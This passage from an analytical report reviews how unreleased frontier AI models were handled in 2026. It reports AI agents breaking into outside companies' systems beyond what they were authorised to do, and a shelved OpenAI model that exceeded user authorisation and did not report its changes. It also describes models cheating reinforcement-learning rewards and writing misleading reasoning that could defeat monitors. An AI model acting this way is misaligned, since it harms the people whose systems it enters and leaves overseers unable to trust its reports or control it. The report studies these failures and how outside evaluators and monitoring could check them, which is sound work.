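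| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | The first two were released, Mythos 5 only to partners | April | 30 July, after at least three months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No, but a later version was | January | 9 September, after more than seven months |

Anthropic notified the organisations within four days of starting to look for incidents. The long delays occurred because it had not looked earlier. Hugging Face had noticed an intruder in its own systems, which led to OpenAI's disclosure and then to Anthropic's. If Hugging Face had not noticed, Anthropic might never have discovered its own incidents.

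In early August Meta became the third big developer to report such a case. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test that Irregular had also misconfigured. Nolan writes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given those models internet access.

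Disclosing the incidents quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In September the company said it regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose quickly. Early disclosure is still the better choice, because waiting for a full analysis leaves victims uninformed. But the first account of an incident is the one most people read, and this one was too reassuring.

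### Astra, announced before release

In August OpenAI told the public that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, as Axios reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It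 kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The public therefore had 27 days' notice that the model might be dangerous. That is much better than the silence about Mythos Preview until the leak in March, though OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and had to explain a delay anyway. OpenAI also wrote that, under a new rule, Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, much like the 24-hour review that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview.

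### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed the story the same day. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

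Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within what the user had authorised or tell the user what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both. A user can undo an unauthorised change if the model reports it, but may never find one that it doesn't report.

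IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the newspapers gave no new release date. The cancellation followed a separate pause in developing highly capable models and the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways. The newspapers did not link GPT-6.1 Astra to those incidents.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, since OpenAI gave up an imminent launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product. It is harder to tell how bad the results were, because a shelved model normally has no system card and Jain said publicly which tests the model had failed but not by how much.

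Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not make that decision. The federal review would not have been much of a substitute, because its threshold measures hacking, and a model could pass easily while deceiving its users about what it had done to their files.

A company that cancels a model's release may also still use it internally. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as at release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had to pass the new evaluation before internal use, either it failed and most staff never got it, or it passed a test easier than the one for release, and outsiders could not tell which.

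GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has separate sections on internal deployment and deception. The next day the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its precautions in three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

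Models in training now work without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that staff can also cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. These rules address the failures at Hugging Face quite directly. But the 35 seconds matter less than how long someone takes to give the order. In June, the staff on call had an alert and let the test continue.

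### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An unreleased model's work sometimes shows how capable it is. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had also helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

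A result like this is unusually good evidence because other mathematicians can check it without having access to the model or trusting the company. It sets a minimum for what the model can do in one field. But it does not show when the company trained the model, how many people use it or how it behaves when a task is impossible.

Companies also choose which results to publish. A celebrated proof attracts customers and recruits, but a dangerous discovery may stay private, as some cryptography findings did that autumn. Anyone who judged unreleased models only by their published successes would overestimate how much companies reveal and underestimate the risks.

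### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates, who described those models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

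They disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable. Others wanted to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use, perhaps selling products built on them for science or business. A third group thought companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

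The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and more capable models find more ways to cheat. The second is that newer models show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said of models smarter than their makers, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

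Accounts from two dozen people can show that a debate exists, but not how many of their colleagues are on each side. The most worried may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter. The companies' own reports strongly support the first technical reason, since OpenAI found that Internal Model 1's training had rewarded cheating.

The evidence for the second is more mixed. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their hacking in July, and the company found that software reading their reasoning would have caught them. At Anthropic, however, one of the new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. That reasoning may not have been a deliberate cover story, but it would have defeated the monitor just as effectively.

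The claim of a large internal lead is also more plausible for November than for the summer. The internal research model involved in Anthropic's incidents was only about as capable as Mythos 5, which selected partners could already use. The Riemann proof suggests the lead had grown by autumn, at least in mathematics.

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

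The Hugging Face incident shows that Anthropic is right about this, because Internal Model 1 harmed that company while nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, and limits how many copies run and for whom. It offers less protection against a model that cannot be controlled, because the company's staff may give the model private code, computing power and a part in building the next one. Employees who think a model is too dangerous to sell therefore need a separate argument that it is safe to use at work.

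To outsiders, keeping models in-house for safety would also look exactly like the commercial hoarding that Patel predicted. A company might sincerely believe that its best model was too dangerous to release while benefiting from being the only one to have it. The public would need to see the test results to judge which motive was stronger.

### Resigning or staying

Some employees criticized their companies under their own names, but only as they left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls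 and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' October article *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

Robinson's departure is the most relevant to unreleased models. Outsiders depend heavily on a company's safety reports, and Robinson, who was in charge of writing OpenAI's, had lost confidence in the company. That doesn't make the reports false, and outsiders can't easily check a charge as broad as a broken culture.

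The disagreement at Anthropic was partly among people who took the danger very seriously. Coxon concluded that the danger was a reason to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. In September he also quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which said that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

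On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took Coxon's side in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a reasonable case for his advice. Capable people help a company move faster even when they work on safety, and their presence reassures customers and officials. If enough of them left at once, the company would have to slow down or explain itself. But that pressure will weaken as models take over more of the work.

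The best recent argument for staying at an AI company is the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers inside OpenAI raised concerns about the model, and the company cancelled its release. If those researchers had resigned in the summer, someone less careful might have run the tests. People who leave also soon lose their knowledge of the newest models. Based on Buck's estimate of how far insiders are ahead of the public, a former employee's knowledge is out of date within a few months.

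But staying helps only if managers listen. The OpenAI team saw the first signs in late May, yet the agents carried on for nearly two more months. An employee deciding whether to stay might reasonably ask what happened after a colleague last gave a serious warning. At OpenAI in 2026, that varied from month to month.

### What employees can disclose

An employee who wants the public to know about a dangerous internal model has few safe options. California's whistleblower law protects certain reports to the authorities and to managers, but not conversations with journalists. Facts about an unreleased model are usually confidential, so an employee who reveals them risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit. It is much safer to give general warnings about culture or extinction, though readers will find these much harder to act on.

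Anonymity lowers the risk for the source, but readers can't tell whether a frightening claim comes from someone who ran the tests or someone who heard about them secondhand. Staff who resign are easier to believe, but they lose their salary and any influence over the next decision.

Anthropic has tried a different approach for the hacking incidents, which METR is investigating independently. Their agreement gives METR access to employees and permits those employees to share confidential information, so they can describe what went wrong without losing their jobs. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers incidents that Anthropic had already made public.

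## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the companies

METR's investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents was one of several arrangements in 2026 for outsiders to examine models that the public could not use. Early in the year METR tested the best internal models of four companies. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and six companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits. All of these arrangements were voluntary. How much the public learns depends on what a company shows the evaluators and what it lets them publish.

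### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends the model questions and tasks through an interface, as a customer would. This shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. If the model doesn't produce a working attack, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. Nobody needs permission to test a public model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the developers' involvement. To test an unreleased model, the evaluator needs an invitation from the company, which can set conditions on publishing.

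At the next level, the company provides a version without safeguards. It may also show the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The evaluator can then measure what a thief or jailbreaker could do with the model, and look for signs of scheming in its reasoning. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview, its staff suppressed the internal signals by which the model recognised tests. An outsider who can only send requests to the model can't do this.

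Even a perfect test of the model would not show how the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. At OpenAI in June, for example, staff received an alert and let the test continue, which no test of the model could have predicted.

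Evaluators need internal documents, logs and interviews to learn about a company's procedures. When METR reviewed a trial version of Anthropic's risk report in 2025, the company gave it unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outside access helps. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but only someone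 with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

This level is weak because the company usually chooses the documents, and an evaluator has to know what to ask for. At the highest level, evaluators have an employee's access and can look for themselves. They can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to staff directly. With that access, they might have come across the message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They still can't read everything in a large company, so they may overlook a problem in plain view.

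Wider access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Intruders had got into Mythos Preview through a supplier, however, so a company has good reason to ask how well its evaluators protect what they learn.

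### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial of the second and third levels at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about how they used, monitored and controlled AI agents internally.

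To find out whether such agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company, METR examined their means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its private evidence could appear in public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. As a safeguard, METR stated that, apart from cases identified in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is much better than not knowing whether anything important is missing.

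The study also covered only one assessment period. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview eight days after it began, so the company's "most capable" model changed during the study. METR published in May, about two months after the period ended. A yearly study of this kind could miss several generations of internal models.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and has roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay published largely in response to the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods and finished models.

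The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for this arrangement. METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in. But testing before release would not have covered Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never planned to release. Apollo makes a similar argument, though it has an interest because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

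On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators needed expertise and tests that others could repeat, as well as access.

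METR controls its own conclusions, but not the private evidence behind them, which remains under Anthropic's control. News reports on these terms seem to conflict because they stressed different parts. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could require redactions.

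The first large assessment under such terms came out on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

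Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers can't judge whether the evidence supports those conclusions. This is a serious limit because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

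The spring study had far fewer important redactions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since facts about how a company speeds up its research are unusually valuable to competitors. But the public also needs to know how fast that research is moving, and this is among the most important things for it to know about unreleased models. An evaluator with an employee's access will keep finding evidence that is both important and commercially sensitive.

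### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker NVIDIA. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

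| Layer | What companies should do | What the layer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much risk should stop training or a release |
| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether this team can overrule the people building the model |
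| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, what they may see, how often they check, and whether they may publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the control teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | How quickly, and what happens if it doesn't |

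The first layer covers training, so the accord applies to models long before release. The June executive order lets the government see a model only shortly before outside partners get it, unless the developer chooses to share it earlier. "Deployment" might also include internal use, though lawyers have argued about that word in other rules.

Much of this was already normal practice. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading companies had internal controls, but that these had sometimes failed, as in the Hugging Face incident. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that report is right, a team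 that detects problems is of little use unless someone can make executives act. Under the accord, the independent board committee is meant to do this, but its directors depend on the company for most of what they know.

### The case for private evaluation

The signatories' best argument is that private evaluators can start sooner. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, while METR was working inside Anthropic within a month of the Hugging Face break-in. Private evaluators have also seen more than regulators are entitled to see. California's officials, for example, have no right to test an internal model, while METR has tested such models, read their reasoning and interviewed the staff who work with them.

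Anthropic argues that publishing all the evidence is not a realistic alternative, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine that evidence in private and give the public a reasoned conclusion. Zuckerberg defended the accord's several layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

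But evaluators may not yet know how to audit these risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies usually don't make claims precise enough to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards.

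Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators test those claims and report on them publicly. An evaluator could already check, for example, a company's claim that its monitoring covers every agent with access to its training code. Nobody can yet check as confidently a claim that a model has no hidden goals. Apollo's approach suits claims that evaluators can check reliably, but for those they can't, Cotra is right that a private verdict is a poor substitute for published evidence.

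### Who pays

In ordinary financial audits, the company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Its funding comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's business, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a financial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

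Social ties can bias evaluators, as money can. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the problem will be hard to avoid while the field is small, because people who know frontier AI well enough to evaluate it often know the people who build it.

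Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff. This should be easier to fix. METR recommends assessing three subjects: alignment, control of internal agents, and the acceleration of AI research. If each took as many people as the autumn assessment, continuous coverage of all six signatories would require

2.5 × 3 × 6 = 45

full-time evaluators. That is a large team for a nonprofit, but small compared with the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest.

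### After a bad finding

METR has published criticism of a company that was giving it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

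Three months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff much more access rather than cutting METR off, which is a good sign. METR then criticised the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

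METR could publish that view, but it couldn't make Anthropic accept it or change anything. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

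Publishing evaluators' findings still puts some pressure on a company, because customers, journalists and officials can act on an unfavorable report. This works best when the company cares about its reputation for safety, as Anthropic does. A company that cared less could decline to invite evaluators, or let the agreement lapse after the first embarrassing report.

### Does the accord bind anyone?

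The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the document does not rule out later laws or regulations. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

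A company could make its promise enforceable by writing it into its published safety framework, since California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the company would decide how much to promise. The federal government can also pressure companies, as it did when it forced Fable 5 offline, but nobody can predict whether it would do so over a missed audit.

Critics want legislation. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy post, used METR's four-company study to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. A law could settle what the accord leaves open, especially what evaluators may see and publish, and could stop a company from dismissing evaluators over a bad report. Amodei agrees at least in part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he includes embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

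Anthropic has the clearest record of follow-through, with METR's team in its offices and a critical report already public. OpenAI has published principles for outside assessments. METR's list of risk assessments contains only the four-company trial and the autumn assessment at Anthropic, so METR has not reported a new one at any of the other five signatories since they signed.

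## Cryptography findings withheld in late 2026

While METR's staff were inside Anthropic studying its models, the company was keeping secret a discovery those models had helped to make. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish how they did it. A company can switch off a dangerous model, but anyone else working on the same mathematical problem may still find these weaknesses.

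Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping data private and proving who sent it. Much of it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A bank's website and a customer's browser can agree on a secret key over an open line because an eavesdropper would have to solve such a problem to work out the key. A weakness is a faster solution than people had thought possible. The time it saves an attacker can be too small to matter in practice or large enough to make the cryptographic method useless.

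### What the companies said and what reporters heard

Anthropic publishes some of its cryptography research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to attack a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are different from these.

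The public first heard of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat". Both assessments can be right if the danger is serious but not immediate.

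Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST-approved post-quantum standards.

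The companies did not mention a pause in research, or a request for one, in the statement. The claim of a pause comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), in Axios, added that private talks had begun in the summer and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates from that report.

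| | Companies' statement of 5 December | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who made findings | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google too, to a lesser extent |
| Pause in research | No mention | Anthropic from October, Google from November, OpenAI by 30 November |
| Who may continue | No mention, though few people can see the findings | A small team that coordinates with the NSA |
| New rules | No mention | Under discussion at the NSA |

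On 8 December the NSA responded to the reports by denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A narrow pause in one field would be consistent with that denial.

Several newsrooms reported the request, so it probably happened, though they may have shared some sources. It is less certain that the research stopped, since the companies could have restricted access to old findings while still looking for new ones. In their statement, the companies also cited an argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, which suggests they doubted that a long pause was wise. But the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline six months earlier, so neither company could assume that refusing a government request would have no consequences.

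The companies may not have been legally required to tell anyone. A mathematical discovery made in a test would not normally count as a critical safety incident under California's law.

### Disclosing an ordinary software flaw

Security researchers handle software flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer in private and sets a deadline for a fix, often 90 days. The finder publishes the details after the maintainer has sent users the fix, but may publish sooner if the maintainer misses the deadline. Secrecy gives the maintainer a head start on attackers, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the problem.

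Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, suited this routine. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that it was a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular software library for encryption, and that it let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. The mathematics was sound, so OpenSSL's small team only had to correct its code, and server owners could install the new version and replace their keys. Even so, the flaw was hard to keep secret, because researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within weeks of each other, after everyone had overlooked it for two years.

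### Why mathematics is different

No single organization maintains a widely used cryptographic method. NIST can withdraw its approval, but thousands of companies have built the same methods into browsers, bank cards, cars and factory equipment. Privately telling all of them about a weakness would in effect publish it. Each company also has to replace the method rather than apply a small fix, and the replacement works only when the devices at both ends of a connection support it.

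Replacing a weakened cryptographic method can take more than a decade. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack on SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of files. The main web browsers did not stop trusting security certificates based on SHA-1 until early 2017, within weeks of the first complete attack, so early publication had given defenders barely enough time. It did not give them enough time to replace MD5, an older fingerprinting method. Researchers published a working attack on MD5 in 2004, yet the spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, had used a related one to pass itself off as a Microsoft update.

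Replacing an encryption method also does nothing for messages that an attacker has already recorded. The NSA warned in its release that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for this problem. Suppose that a hospital has to keep records private for *x* years, that it will take *y* years to replace its cryptography, and that an attacker will be able to break the old method in *z* years. Some records will become readable too soon if

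*x* + *y* > *z*.

With *x* = 10 and *y* = 3, the hospital is safe only if the attack is at least 13 years away. Keeping quiet about a weakness can raise *z*, because attackers don't know where to look. But it also raises *y*, because nobody hurries to replace a method they believe is sound. By this rule, delaying a warning by six months is worthwhile only if it delays attackers by more than six months. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Without the dates of discovery, though, outsiders can't tell how long defenders waited.

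The officials and companies compromised by telling everyone what to move to without explaining what was wrong. This was possible only because NIST had finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA also wants operators to build systems in which they can easily swap one encryption method for another (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), which would make the next weakness less disruptive.

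The compromise still reveals some information. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. Outside experts immediately began searching the list for clues. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that break important systems. A vaguer warning would have given fewer clues but would also have been easier to ignore.

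Soghoian also questions who should decide. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw it knows about or keep it for spying. He considers that process biased towards secrecy, and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics at all. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so it may want the companies to keep a finding quiet for its own use, which is a good reason to involve officials from outside the intelligence agencies.

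### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, one of its employees, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers without mentioning where he worked. He warned that people who published cryptography papers, or presented them at international meetings, might be violating arms export law. The institute, which had a symposium planned for that October, told authors that it was up to them to settle the legal question.

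One of the speakers was Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Stanford's lawyer was confident of defending Hellman but worried about his students, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of RSA, a public-key method, stopped mailing out their paper for some months while lawyers reviewed the matter. They published it in February 1978.

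The NSA maintained that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later agreed. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to block such papers would violate the First Amendment. In a rare public speech in January 1979, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued that unrestricted publication could damage both the agency's spying and the security of the government's own messages, and he asked researchers for restraint.

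The American Council on Education convened a study group at the agency's request. In February 1981, the group proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publishing. If the agency objected and the author disagreed, an advisory committee would consider the case, but the author could still publish. Hellman was a member of the group. Another member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and withdrawn it after protests.

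Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes. Others never took part. As the field grew, researchers held their own conferences and published openly, and the scheme faded without becoming law. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman, at the NSA's request. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

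In 2026 the agency needed the agreement of only three companies, which already gave it their models to test, rather than of every mathematician interested in codes. It also had a stronger reason to ask for restraint. In the 1970s it worried largely that the public would learn to make codes it couldn't break, whereas in 2026 it worried that others would learn to break codes everyone uses. But the 1981 scheme had published rules and a way to settle disputes, and the public has seen neither for the 2026 request.

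### How soon will others find the same results?

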